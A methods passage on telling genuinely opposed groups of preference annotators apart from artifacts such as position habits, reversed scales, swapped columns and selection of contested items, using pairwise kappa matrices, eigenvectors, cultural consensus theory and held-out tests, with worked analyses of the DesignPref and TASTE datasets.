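Numerical scores need a different test, because raters who use different parts of the scale can have a negative alpha even when their scores are positively correlated, as happened with one pair in the emoji study. The test compares every two systems on each prompt, records which output each rater scored higher, and computes agreement on those choices. Adding a point to all of a rater's scores doesn't change the choices.

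Some conflict may remain after this. When *Two Emojis of Difference* ranked the eight systems by each annotator's average scores, two annotators' rankings had a correlation of −0.36, so they ordered 19 of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite ways. Two random rankings would conflict at least that much about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence of opposition. But one annotator gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no more for longer outputs. This difference in taste, or at least in how they understood the task, would be worth testing on new items.

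### Position habits

Suppose one rater always picks the response on the left and another always picks the one on the right. If both see the same order, they choose opposite responses on every pair and Fleiss' kappa is −1, although neither prefers one response to the other. If the project randomizes the order separately for each rater, their choices match on half the pairs and kappa is zero.

A weaker position habit can have the same effect. Suppose two raters have identical preferences, but each independently chooses by position on a share $h$ of the pairs. They agree whenever both judge by content, and half the time when only one does. When both choose by position, whether they agree depends on which position each favors and the order in which each sees the two items.

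| Habits and order | Kappa | $h = 0.42$ | $h = 0.72$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite habits, same order | $1-2h$ | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| Same habit, same order | $1-2h+2h^2$ | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Order drawn separately for each rater | $(1-h)^2$ | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The two values of $h$ come from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines language models choosing between two texts. Across four sets of results, order decided about 42 percent of the items. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, position decided 72 percent of the choices involving its own product descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that models differ in which position they favor, so annotators on the same panel could plausibly have opposite habits. These measurements are of models, and the size of the effect may differ among human annotators. People do sometimes choose one side regardless of content,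 and *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generation, discards the answers of those who do so on almost every comparison.

The simplest way to detect a habit of favoring one side is to check how often an annotator chooses the left response. Over 100 pairs in random order, someone without this habit will nearly always choose it between 40 and 60 times. A more sensitive test is to repeat some pairs with the order reversed and count how often the annotator picks the same side both times, although people also change their answers for other reasons.

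*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a large order effect found with this test. A trained evaluator was right on 94.9 percent of pairs when the preferred reply always came first. When each pair was shown in both orders, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first on 75.8 percent of pairs. With the effect of order removed, its accuracy was 64.7 percent. If $s(c,r)$ is the score with the preferred reply $c$ first and $s(r,c)$ is the score with the rejected reply $r$ first, half their difference measures the response to content and half their sum measures the response to order.

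Randomising the order of responses once per pair balances a comparison between two systems but does not protect the agreement coefficient, because all the raters still see the same order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses a stricter remedy, drawing a new order for every judgment by a model. The labels must then identify each response by a fixed arbitrary letter rather than by its place on the screen. Separate orders remove the false opposition but not the noise, as the last row of the table shows.

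### Reversed scales and swapped columns

A rater who thinks 1 is the best score, when it is the worst, looks exactly like someone with the opposite preferences. So does a rater whose "chosen" and "rejected" columns were swapped during a file merge. If the two labels are equally common, the swap reverses the sign of each of that rater's pairwise coefficients.

If three annotators share the same preferences and each has a fidelity of 0.9, each pair has a kappa of 0.64. Accidentally swapping one annotator's columns leaves one pair at 0.64 and moves the other two to −0.64. The pooled coefficient falls to −0.21, and no statistic computed from these labels can distinguish the mistake from a real dissenter.

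A few control items can distinguish a rater with a reversed scale from one with opposed preferences. Each is a pair in which one response is empty, off topic or in the wrong language. People who disagree about politics or style will still reject that response, while a rater with a reversed scale will consistently choose it. Schmidt and colleagues used a similar check, inserting off-topic documents into some tasks and discarding the review of any annotator who gave one a grade above zero. Here it is better to look at the pattern of failures before discarding anyone, because failing every control item suggests a reversal, which the analyst can correct, whereas failing about half suggests inattention.

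A swap in the data file may affect only one batch. If so, computing each annotator's agreement with the others by date, batch and software version will show a sudden change of sign, which a change of mind would rarely produce.

### Selecting contested items

Researchers who study disagreement often keep only the items on which annotators disagreed, and this selection alone can make the coefficient negative. If 20 raters split 10 to 10 on every selected pair, the vote shares never vary and Fleiss' kappa is $-1/19$, or about −0.05, the lower limit for a panel of that size.

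Keeping only the pairs on which annotators split evenly produces a negative kappa even if the annotators have no preferences. If 20 people labeled 10,000 pairs by tossing coins, they would split 10 to 10 on about 1,800 of them, or 18 percent. Kappa on those pairs is −0.05. A bootstrap would not detect the problem, because every resample has the same kappa and the interval has no width. A looser rule that keeps the pairs on which no more than 12 of the 20 people agree gives a kappa of about −0.03.

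Routine quality control can also produce negative values without opposed preferences, and on a larger scale. Some projects ask for a third label only when the first two differ. Two annotators with the same preferences and a fidelity of 0.9 differ on 18 percent of the pairs. Each of those pairs gets a two-to-one vote, so its three labels agree in one comparison out of three. Fleiss' kappa over the pairs with three labels is −0.33, although the same annotators would have a kappa of 0.64 over the whole dataset.

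This arithmetic applies only when the labels used to select the items are also used to compute the coefficient. Schmidt and colleagues oversampled comparisons between search systems on which two automatic metrics disagreed, and these made up 221 of their 311 comparisons. Their annotators' choices still had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.51. Harder items may lower agreement, but they do not force it below chance.

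To test for this, the analyst can collect new labels on the selected items and compute the coefficient from those alone. If the twenty annotators label at random, the coefficient will return to about zero, but if they form two equal and firmly opposed groups, it will be −0.05 again. If new labels are too expensive, the analyst can select items using the labels from half of the annotators and compute the coefficient from the other half.

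### When to look for groups

A search for opposed groups is justified when the dataset meets these conditions:

- The interval for the pooled coefficient lies below zero, or some pairwise coefficients are clearly negative even if the pooled one is not. Among many pairs of annotators, a few will look opposed by chance.
- With two equally common labels, the annotators in question match on fewer than half of their shared items.
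- The negative value remains when chance comes from each annotator's own marginals or, for scores, when choices replace the scores.
- The annotators saw separately randomised orders, or they show no habit of choosing one side.
- They choose the sensible response on control items.
- The items come from an unselected sample, or the negative value appears again in new labels.

If the project did not record the order in which annotators saw the responses, it is impossible to tell from the existing labels whether annotators preferred the responses they chose or habitually chose the one in a particular position. To find out, the same annotators need to judge a sample of the pairs again, with each pair in a new random order.

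## Grouping annotators by who agrees with whom, and testing the groups

The analyst starts with a record of who cast each vote and measures how much each pair of annotators agrees. The analyst then looks for a division into groups that would explain the pattern, and tests it on items that weren't used to find it.

### The matrix of pairwise coefficients

The kappas for every pair of annotators form a square matrix with one row and one column per annotator and 1s on the diagonal. If the labels are randomly assigned letters, kappa is about 2p − 1, where p is the share of items on which the two annotators match. Two people who match on 18 of 25 items have a kappa of about 0.44.

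Most of these numbers are less precise than they look. When two annotators share $m$ items and their labels are unrelated, the formula given earlier for coin-tossing raters reduces to

$$\text{standard error of kappa} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

When the true kappa is zero, the standard error is 0.2 for 25 shared items, 0.1 for 100 and 0.04 for 600. For other values, it is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, so it is 0.15 for a true kappa of −0.64 and 25 items.

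The highest and lowest values in the matrix are more misleading than a typical one. If 20 annotators labelled items by tossing coins and each of the 190 pairs shared 25 items, the lowest kappa would typically be −0.52, from a pair that matched on 6 items. With 600 shared items, the lowest would be about −0.11. *DKPro Agreement* (Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues, 2014) describes software that picks out the pairs of raters with the highest and lowest agreement. This helps to spot a swapped column, but in a small dataset the lowest value may be due to chance alone.

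Real opposition affects many cells of the agreement matrix at once. If E and F both oppose A, they should agree with each other and oppose everyone who agrees with A. Methods that use the whole matrix test for this consistency.

### Finding two sides from the signs of an eigenvector

Suppose six annotators judge the same pairs of responses. A, B, C and D share one set of preferences, and E and F have the opposite preference on every item. Their fidelities, from A to F, are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.80, so D is close to guessing. For an annotator with fidelity $q$, let $d = 2q - 1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who never errs. The true kappa of annotators $i$ and $j$ is then $d_i d_j$ if they are in the same group and $-d_i d_j$ if they are in opposed groups.

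| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| B | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 | −0.64 | −0.48 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.07 | −0.56 | −0.42 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| E | −0.72 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.08 | 1 | 0.48 |
| F | −0.54 | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 1 |
| **Leading eigenvector** | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.46 | −0.38 |

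The 15 pairwise coefficients average −0.06, which is all that a pooled coefficient would show.

The last row gives each annotator a weight. The calculation starts with any set of weights. Each step replaces every annotator's weight with the sum of coefficient times weight across that annotator's row, then rescales all the weights. The steps repeat until the weights settle, when each sum is 3.33 times the annotator's own weight. This multiple is the eigenvalue, and the weights form the leading eigenvector. They maximize the total of $\kappa_{ij} w_i w_j$ over all pairs, for weights of a fixed overall size. The total grows when annotators who agree have weights of the same sign and those who disagree have weights of opposite signs.

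The signs of the weights put A, B, C and D in one group and E and F in the other. Which group is positive is arbitrary. D's weight is so close to zero that its sign tells us almost nothing. With 100 shared items, all of D's coefficients are within one standard error of zero. It is safer to leave such an annotator out of both groups.

Two of the four-rater datasets described earlier, one with fixed alliances and one with rotating alliances, had the same pooled value of −1/3, but the eigenvalues of the matrix distinguish them. With fixed alliances, the leading eigenvalue is 4 and the others are 0. With rotating alliances, the three largest eigenvalues are all 4/3, so no division of the raters is better than the alternatives.

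Noise also produces a leading eigenvector, so the size of the eigenvalue matters. If twenty people label 25 items by tossing coins, the leading eigenvalue will be about 3, and with 600 items it will be about 1.4. For twenty annotators in two opposed groups with a fidelity of 0.9, it would be about 13.

If the groups disagree only on some kinds of item, every coefficient in the matrix may be positive. The leading eigenvector then has weights of one sign and reflects what all the annotators share, while the groups appear in the signs of the next eigenvector. In that case the next eigenvector always has mixed signs, even if there are no groups, so its signs are not evidence of groups unless a test on new items confirms the split.

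### How many answer keys do the annotators have?

Anthropologists met a similar problem in interviews, where they wanted to know which informants were knowledgeable but did not know the right answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a solution that became known as cultural consensus theory. They assume that all informants share one answer key, that they answer independently, and that informant $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses among $L$ options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

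$$D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}.$$

Correcting for guessing leaves $D_iD_j$. With two equally common labels this is the kappa in the table above, and $D$, which the theory calls competence, is the same quantity as $d$. Since there are many more pairs than people, the pairs determine the individual values. Three coefficients are enough to find A's:

$$d_A^2 = \frac{\kappa_{AB}\,\kappa_{AC}}{\kappa_{BC}} = \frac{0.72\times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81,$$

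so $d_A$ is 0.9 and A's fidelity is 0.95. With real data, factor analysis finds the values whose products best fit all the cells off the diagonal.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. Estimates of the students' competence based only on their agreement with each other had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores against the correct answers.

The method requires a single answer key. If the data meet that condition, everyone should have a positive loading on the first factor of the matrix, and that factor should be several times as large as the second. When 24 people in Guatemala sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variance, the second explained 8 percent, and no loading was negative. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, the first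 two factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative loadings. This pattern could mean that there were two cultures with opposite beliefs, so Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive loadings on their own. They again found two factors of similar size and some negative loadings, and concluded that there was no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines. The same check is useful for preference data, because annotators should be treated as a group only if they agree with one another.

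Later researchers turned "several times as large" into a rule of thumb that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives ratios for eight datasets, four of them below 3, and reports that a single-key model performed well on data that did not meet this threshold.

For opposed groups the rule has a more serious fault. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, prove that the correlation between two respondents is a product of three correlations: each respondent's with his or her own group's answer key, and the two keys' with each other. In the notation above,

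$$\kappa_{ij} = d_i\,d_j\,r,$$

where $r$ is 1 within a group and, across groups, equals 1 minus twice the share of items on which the groups want opposite things. If the preferences are exactly opposite, $r$ is −1 and the whole matrix still has a single factor. The six annotators above would pass the 3:1 test as one culture, and only the negative loadings of E and F would show otherwise.

For two groups of equal size and competence, the ratio of the two factors is $(1+|r|)/(1-|r|)$, which reaches 3 when $r$ is 0.5 or −0.5. So, apart from sampling error, two such groups pass the test whenever they conflict on less than a quarter or more than three quarters of the items. The test detects groups with loosely related preferences better than groups with opposite ones.

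Applied studies guard against this to different degrees. *Physician professionalism*, a study of different generations of doctors, requires the 3:1 ratio and fewer than 5 percent negative competence scores, which still allows one consistent dissenter in a cohort of 28. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* counts the competence scores outside the range from 0 to 1 and repeats the analysis for urban and rural respondents separately. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the ratio to panels of four simulated people for each of 20 countries and finds medians of 22 and 23 with two language models. Two exactly opposed camps could produce the same ratios, but the simulated people agreed on about 95 percent of the scenarios, which rules out opposition.

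Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, replace the ratio with a more direct measure of how well one answer key and a set of competence scores predict what people said. The key of A, B and C would predict E's choices far worse than a coin flip would, so this approach suits preference data better.

To estimate the number of keys, Anders and colleagues count the large eigenvalues and fit models with about that many groups. They then simulate 500 datasets from each fitted model and keep the model with the fewest groups among those whose simulated eigenvalues follow the same pattern as the real ones. On artificial data with three groups of 20 people and 30 items, models with one or two groups failed this check. A three-group model passed and put everyone in the right group, and a four-group model also passed but left its fourth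 group empty. In other trials, groups of six were large enough with 30 items. Their model is for continuous answers, but Anders and Batchelder had already published a version for two-way choices in 2012, and their *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (2015) added one for ordered answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". The eigenvalue check ignores signs, so it can also miss exactly opposite keys.

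### Clustering by distance

Language researchers more often use general clustering methods. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compute kappa for every pair of annotators on the items they share and use $1-\kappa$ as a distance, so perfect agreement gives 0 and perfect opposition gives 2. For tasks that allow several labels per item, they replace kappa with the overlap between the two annotators' sets of labels. They then apply k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's centre. They label each item by majority vote within each cluster and train the models on these cluster labels.

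They report results on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Clustering happened in only 15 of them, because in the others the same few people labeled every item and each person became a cluster. On 11 of those 15, an ensemble with one model per cluster scored higher than an ensemble with one model per annotator. It also scored higher than a model trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15. Some gains were large, such as for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where the score rose from 24.0 with a model per annotator to 51.4 with a model per cluster.

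Grouping annotators may help because they share perspectives, but Belay and colleagues also point out that merging annotators gives each model more data, regardless of who is grouped together. In the Pidgin data, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, far too few to train a good model. A comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much grouping by agreement contributes.

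Two of its design choices make it unsuitable for finding opposed groups. One is that it sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item. That number doesn't indicate how many points of view the annotators hold, but k-means returns however many clusters are specified. With three clusters, and the six annotators' rows of distances from above as coordinates, k-means would put A, B and C together, E and F together, and D alone. D's near-random labels would then count as a third perspective with a third of the votes.

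The other choice is to score the models' final prediction, a majority vote of the clusters, by how well it matches the majority label. A cluster that predicted a minority's preferences perfectly would lose points wherever the minority disagrees with the majority. The results therefore show that clustering can help predict the majority's answer, but not that the clusters are real.

### Estimating what each group wants

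Once there are candidate groups, the next step is to estimate each group's preferences without including its members' mistakes. Ivey's NUTMEG model does this by giving each item one true label per group. Annotator $j$ reports his or her group's label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise "spams", drawing a label from a personal distribution that does not depend on the item. The model estimates the group labels and the $\theta_j$ together. It is close to the theory of Romney and colleagues, but with one answer key per group instead of a single key for everyone.

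Ivey tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one true label. A project that uses such a model to remove bad annotators therefore risks discarding competent people who belong to a minority.

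Recovering the preferences of a smaller group takes many more labels per item. In a simulation where the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, five labels per item were enough to recover 92 percent of the preferences of a minority making up 30 percent of the pool. For a minority of 10 percent, even 15 labels per item would not have been enough. The model overestimates how often groups disagree when they rarely do, so an estimate that two groups differ on a few percent of items is weak evidence that they differ at all.

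On real data, with groups defined by gender, age, race or education, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions of politeness ratings than the alternatives did. The methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness, and Ivey suspects that these groups did not vary systematically in how they rated it.

The user has to supply the groups for NUTMEG, and an annotator put in the wrong group will look like a spammer. Ivey suggests that clusters based on behaviour could be used as the groups when there is no background information, but has not tested this. Such clustering would also use the same labels both to form the groups and to measure how they differ.

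### Testing the groups on items that did not form them

Any method that sorts annotators by agreement will find groups whose members agree more with each other than with outsiders, because that is how it chose them. With 20 coin-tossers and 25 items, the gap between the average kappa within groups and across them can easily exceed 0.1. The remedy is to form the groups on some items and measure them on others:

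1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, keeping all the response pairs for a prompt together.
2. Build the matrix on one half, choose the groups, and leave out annotators whose weights are near zero.
3. On the other half, average the pairwise coefficients within each group and across groups.
4. Exchange the halves and repeat, then try other random divisions to see how much the result depends on the split.

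If the groups came from noise, all the averages in step 3 will be near zero. If the groups are opposed, the averages will be positive within each group and negative between them. For A, B and C against E and F, the expected values are 0.60 within groups and −0.56 between them. An average between groups that is positive but lower than the averages within them suggests that the groups' preferences partly differ, or that the groups differ mainly in how careful they are.

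Shuffling each item's labels among the people who judged it is a convenient way to estimate how large a gap to expect by chance. Each item keeps the same vote count, so the pooled coefficient doesn't change, but the link between particular annotators and particular sides disappears. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of groups, on 1,000 shuffled datasets gives a range of results to compare with the real one.

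Shuffling also erases differences in reliability. If everyone has the same preferences but half the annotators are careless, the real data will show more structure than the shuffled data even though no groups are opposed. A second simulation accounts for this by using the majority's choice as the only answer key and giving each simulated annotator the estimated fidelity of a real one. Carelessness can lower the average agreement between groups to zero but not below it, so a clearly negative average on held-out items is the strongest evidence of opposed groups, provided that control items have ruled out reversed scales and swapped columns.

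### Repeating items to separate dissenters from unstable raters

An annotator who disagrees with everyone may have unusual preferences or may be answering at random. Asking the annotator to judge some items again helps distinguish the two. If errors on the two occasions are independent, the kappa between the annotator's first and second labels is $d^2$. In the example, this is 0.64 for E, who reliably wants the opposite of what A wants, and 0.01 for D.

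Few projects collect such data. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found only 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. In its experiment, 16 people labeled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2 percent of the time and with each other 66.7 percent of the time. If everyone drew their answers to an item at random from the same distribution, the two figures would be equal. Stable differences between people therefore account for the gap of about 7 points, and most of the disagreement was of a kind that also occurs when one person labels an item twice. The experiment used items with high disagreement in the original datasets, so both figures may be lower than usual.

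*Consistency is Key* proposes reading agreement between annotators together with each annotator's agreement with themselves on repeated items. Low agreement between people who are consistent with themselves suggests different points of view, while low agreement of both kinds suggests ambiguous items or poor work. The experiment did not confirm this. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not explain the agreement rates. The test was weak because the researchers had trouble agreeing on the classifications, with agreement scores from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Repeated items can show that a dissenter is consistent, but finding the reason for the dissent requires other evidence.

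They can also correct a pairwise coefficient for instability. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two self-agreement kappas estimates $r$, the relation between the underlying preferences:

$$r \approx \frac{\kappa_{ij}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{ii}\,\kappa_{jj}}}.$$

Suppose two annotators have a kappa of −0.10. If each has a self-agreement kappa of 0.64, $r$ is about −0.16, and their preferences are nearly unrelated. If each has a self-agreement kappa of 0.12, $r$ is about −0.83, which would mean strong opposition obscured by a lot of noise. The correction is fragile in the second case, because a small error in the 0.12 changes $r$ greatly. With 50 repeated items, the standard error of a self-agreement kappa near zero is 0.14, which is larger than the estimate.

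Repeated items should show the two responses in reversed order, or a habit of choosing the left response will look like a stable preference. People may remember what they chose if the repeat comes only a few minutes later. *Consistency is Key* reviews two studies of timing, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

### Repeating the analysis for each type of item

Opposition on one kind of item can hide from the whole matrix as well as from a single pairwise coefficient. Suppose a pool consists of two equal groups, and members of the same group have a kappa of 0.6 with each other. Members of different groups have a kappa of 0.6 on 80 percent of the items and −0.6 on the other 20 percent. If both labels are equally common throughout, the overall kappa across groups is

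$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times (-0.6) = 0.36.$$

Every cell of the matrix is positive, so the leading eigenvector shows no division. The ratio of the two factors is 4, enough to pass the test for a single culture. But the same groups appear in the signs when only the contested fifth of the items is used.

The whole procedure therefore has to be repeated for each type of item, which makes the estimates less precise. If two annotators share 600 items, about 120 will be of a type that makes up a fifth of the data, and a kappa of −0.6 on those has a standard error of 0.07. If they share only 25 items, about five will be of that type, and the standard error rises to 0.36. For a single type of item, averages over whole groups are usually the only usable figures.

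The item types should be defined by something other than the labels, such as the topic of the prompt, whether the request is risky, or which response is longer. An analyst with no types in mind can look for possible ones in the items on which two groups voted differently, as long as the test uses different items. Testing ten types instead of one also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

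The groups may differ from one type to another. Annotators who take the same side on political prompts may disagree about long answers, and using one fixed grouping for both would obscure both disagreements. Comparing the signs from each type's own matrix shows whether the same people are grouped together each time.

### When annotators share few items

In many preference datasets most cells of the matrix are empty or nearly so. If $M$ annotators supply $c$ labels for each of $N$ items, and the project assigns them at random, two annotators share on average

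$$\frac{N\,c\,(c-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

items. With 100 annotators and three labels on each of 5,000 items, that is about three. A kappa from three items has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so no single coefficient means anything.

The matrix as a whole can still be informative. Instead of kappa, each cell can hold the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, with 0 for pairs who share no items. This gives more weight to cells with more evidence. In this dataset, annotators who labeled by coin toss would produce a leading eigenvalue of about 35. Two groups opposed on every item would produce one of about 190 if their fidelity were 0.9, and about 50 if it were 0.7. Thousands of comparisons that are nearly uninformative on their own can together show a clear division, but testing on held-out items is then even more necessary, and a conflict limited to one type of item may still go undetected.

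Information about annotators' backgrounds also helps. If half the annotators come from one country and half from another, about 7,500 of the 15,000 comparisons in this dataset are between countries, and the average agreement across them has a standard error of about 0.01. Grouping by background can detect only conflicts that follow the recorded backgrounds.

Shared items can't be used to connect annotators who have no links at all. If one team labeled the first half of the data and another team the second half, each team's matrix may show two sides, but the labels don't show which side of one team corresponds to which side of the other. Belay and colleagues leave annotators without common items as an open problem. The direct solution is to collect a common set. Having all 100 annotators judge the same 40 pairs takes 4,000 labels and gives any two annotators a kappa with a standard error of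 at most 0.16.

The alternative is to use similarities between items. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends cultural consensus theory to allow several incompatible answer keys. It represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar items close together. The method can then compare two people who judged different but similar items, so it works with sparse data. Mixture models of rewards apply the same idea to preferences between responses.

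## What public preference datasets show, and why their annotators disagree

Testing for opposed groups requires a dataset that shows who made each judgment and whose annotators judged many of the same items. Few preference datasets meet both conditions. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training set of HPSv2, a large collection of choices between generated images, has only one annotator per comparison. The public release of ImageReward, another such collection, does not show who ranked what.

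MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of text responses, originally included only labels combined across annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) published the individual labels and restored the pairs with high disagreement, which the original HelpSteer2 release of 10,000 pairs left out. Anyone who searched that release for opposed groups would have missed the pairs most likely to show them.

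The table also includes DesignPref, a set of designers' choices between app screens, from the paper *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people answer consistently in two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms.

| Dataset | Who judged what | Suited to testing for opposed groups? |
|---|---|---|
| DesignPref | The same 20 people judged all 600 pairs of app screens | Yes |
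| TASTE | Two panels of five designers ranked images, with each panel judging all of its own prompts | Yes, but the panels are very small |
| HPSv2 test set | Ten fixed annotators ranked images for 400 prompts | Yes |
| MultiPref | Four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of text responses | Only if the same annotators share enough pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs | Only if the same annotators share enough pairs |
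| PluriHarms | 100 identified people rated how harmful prompts were | Yes, for judgments of harm |
| PRISM | Identified people rated chatbot responses, sometimes the same one twice | Better suited to checking whether people repeat their ratings |

DesignPref has the best design for this purpose, but Zhu and colleagues note that its data was not yet public when they submitted their paper.

### DesignPref: twenty people and the same 600 pairs

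Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 400 mobile app screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions. Pairing the screens that share a description gives 600 pairs. Twenty designers judged every pair, choosing one screen and saying whether it was better or much better. If the strength of the choice is ignored, two designers agreed on 62.4 percent of pairs on average, and the mean pairwise kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were both 0.248.

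A positive average limits how many designers can be opposed to the rest. For two groups of $a$ and $b$ designers who are opposed on every pair, with a kappa of $w$ within each group, the formula given earlier for a fixed panel becomes

$$w\,\frac{(a-b)^2 - 20}{380}.$$

Even with $w = 1$, groups of 15 and 5 give only 0.21, less than the observed value. Groups of 16 and 4 can give 0.248, but only if two designers in the same group agree on 88 percent of pairs. Therefore, at most four of the twenty designers could have consistently wanted the opposite of what the others wanted.

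With 600 shared pairs, the standard error of a pairwise kappa is only about 0.04, so such designers would show up as rows of clearly negative values. Peng and colleagues mention none, and neither does *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later paper on what appear to be the same labels.

The limit is looser for some kinds of screen. Average agreement was 72 percent on forms but only 54 to 57 percent on login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of terms. At 54 percent, kappa is about 0.08, and as many as six of the twenty annotators could be wholly opposed to the other fourteen. Each of the 20 kinds of screen has only about 30 of the 600 pairs, so the kappa between two annotators on one kind has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to identify individual dissenters.

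The votes were also less evenly divided than the paper's summary may suggest. The summary gives a disagreement rate of at least 96 percent for 28.5 percent of comparisons. This rate must be relative to the maximum possible disagreement, because even when twenty people split 10 to 10, only 53 percent of the pairs of people differ. On this reading, 28.5 percent of the comparisons split 12 to 8 or closer. Twenty people tossing coins would split that closely 74 percent of the time, and two equal groups who opposed each other on everything and made no errors would always split 10 to 10.

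Peng and colleagues also tested whether modeling each designer separately improves predictions. They fine-tuned UIClip, a model that scores screenshots, on either one designer's labels or everyone's. The personal models, each trained on 360 labels, predicted their designer's choice on new pairs 60.16 percent of the time. A pooled model trained on all 7,200 labels was right 57.45 percent of the time, and one trained on only 360 pooled labels was right 56.73 percent of the time.

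This gain of 2.7 points could come from about three opposed designers or from small differences among all twenty. If a pooled model is right 60 percent of the time for the majority, it will be right about 40 percent of the time for someone who wants the opposite, so each such person among twenty lowers the model's average accuracy by one point. Separate accuracies for each designer would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a pooled model should fall reliably below 50 percent only for someone who is opposed. However, with 120 test pairs per designer, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so only strong opposition would be visible.

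In 2026, Peng and colleagues reported a smaller gain from a method that predicts a new person's choices by giving more weight to earlier participants who answered similarly. Eight answers from the new person raised accuracy from 61.12 to 62.05 percent. The weights cannot be negative, so the method cannot represent someone opposed to all the earlier participants.

In both papers, the models agree with the majority far less often than the designers do. The rates reported in 2026 imply that an individual designer's choice matched the majority's about 70 percent of the time, although each designer's own vote counted toward that majority. Much of the models' error therefore comes from judging the screens poorly rather than from differences among designers.

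### TASTE and the test for cyclic majorities

TASTE includes a test meant to detect groups directly. Four image generators each produced a design for every prompt, and the designers compared these two at a time, which produced each designer's ranking of the four. One panel of five judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and whether the colors, layout and text matched the prompt. Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts.

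Zhu and colleagues computed three statistics, including Kendall's tau, which is the share of the six pairs of designs that two designers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau has the same scale as a pairwise kappa when the labels are equally common. Average tau was positive for every criterion, from 0.103 for color harmony to 0.224 for whether the requested text appeared correctly. The average share of designers in the majority was between 0.72 and 0.77, compared with about 0.69 for random rankings.

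The remaining statistic is the share of prompts with a cyclic majority, where most of the panel prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Random rankings by five people produce such a cycle on 21.1 percent of prompts. The observed rates ranged from 6.2 to 15 percent, and for four of the nine criteria they were significantly lower than chance. Zhu and colleagues argue that a weak shared ranking makes cycles rarer than chance, while factions with different rankings make them more common. They conclude that the low rates rule out factions, so there are no separate groups for a multi-group model to recover.

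That conclusion doesn't follow for two opposed groups. Suppose three designers rank the designs A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The three outvote the two on every pair, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, D and there is no cycle. The larger group on an odd panel always decides the result this way, whatever the two rankings are, if the members of each group agree exactly. Without errors, a cycle requires at least three different rankings, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

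Errors bring some cycles back, but a low cycle rate doesn't show whether annotators share one ranking or split between two opposed ones. The same paper's comparison data also suggest that low rates are common where tastes differ. Cycles appeared in 10.7 percent of five-person panels drawn from about 5,000 people who ranked sushi, and in 14.6 percent of panels drawn from users who rated films.

The average tau, not the cycles, shows that Zhu and colleagues are right to say the panels did not divide into two wholly opposed sides. If a panel of five splits three against two and the groups are exactly opposed, four pairs of designers agree and six conflict, so the average is $-0.2$ times the tau within a group. All nine averages are positive, which rules out such a split across a criterion as a whole.

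One designer against four would give an average of up to $+0.2$, so a single dissenter is harder to rule out. The aesthetics panel did have an outlier. One designer was in the pair that agreed least on every one of the five criteria, and was never in the pair that agreed most. If the lowest pair were random on each criterion, some designer would appear in all five about one time in twenty. On the other panel, one designer was in the lowest pair on three of four criteria. That would happen by chance about three times in four, so it is no evidence of an outlier.

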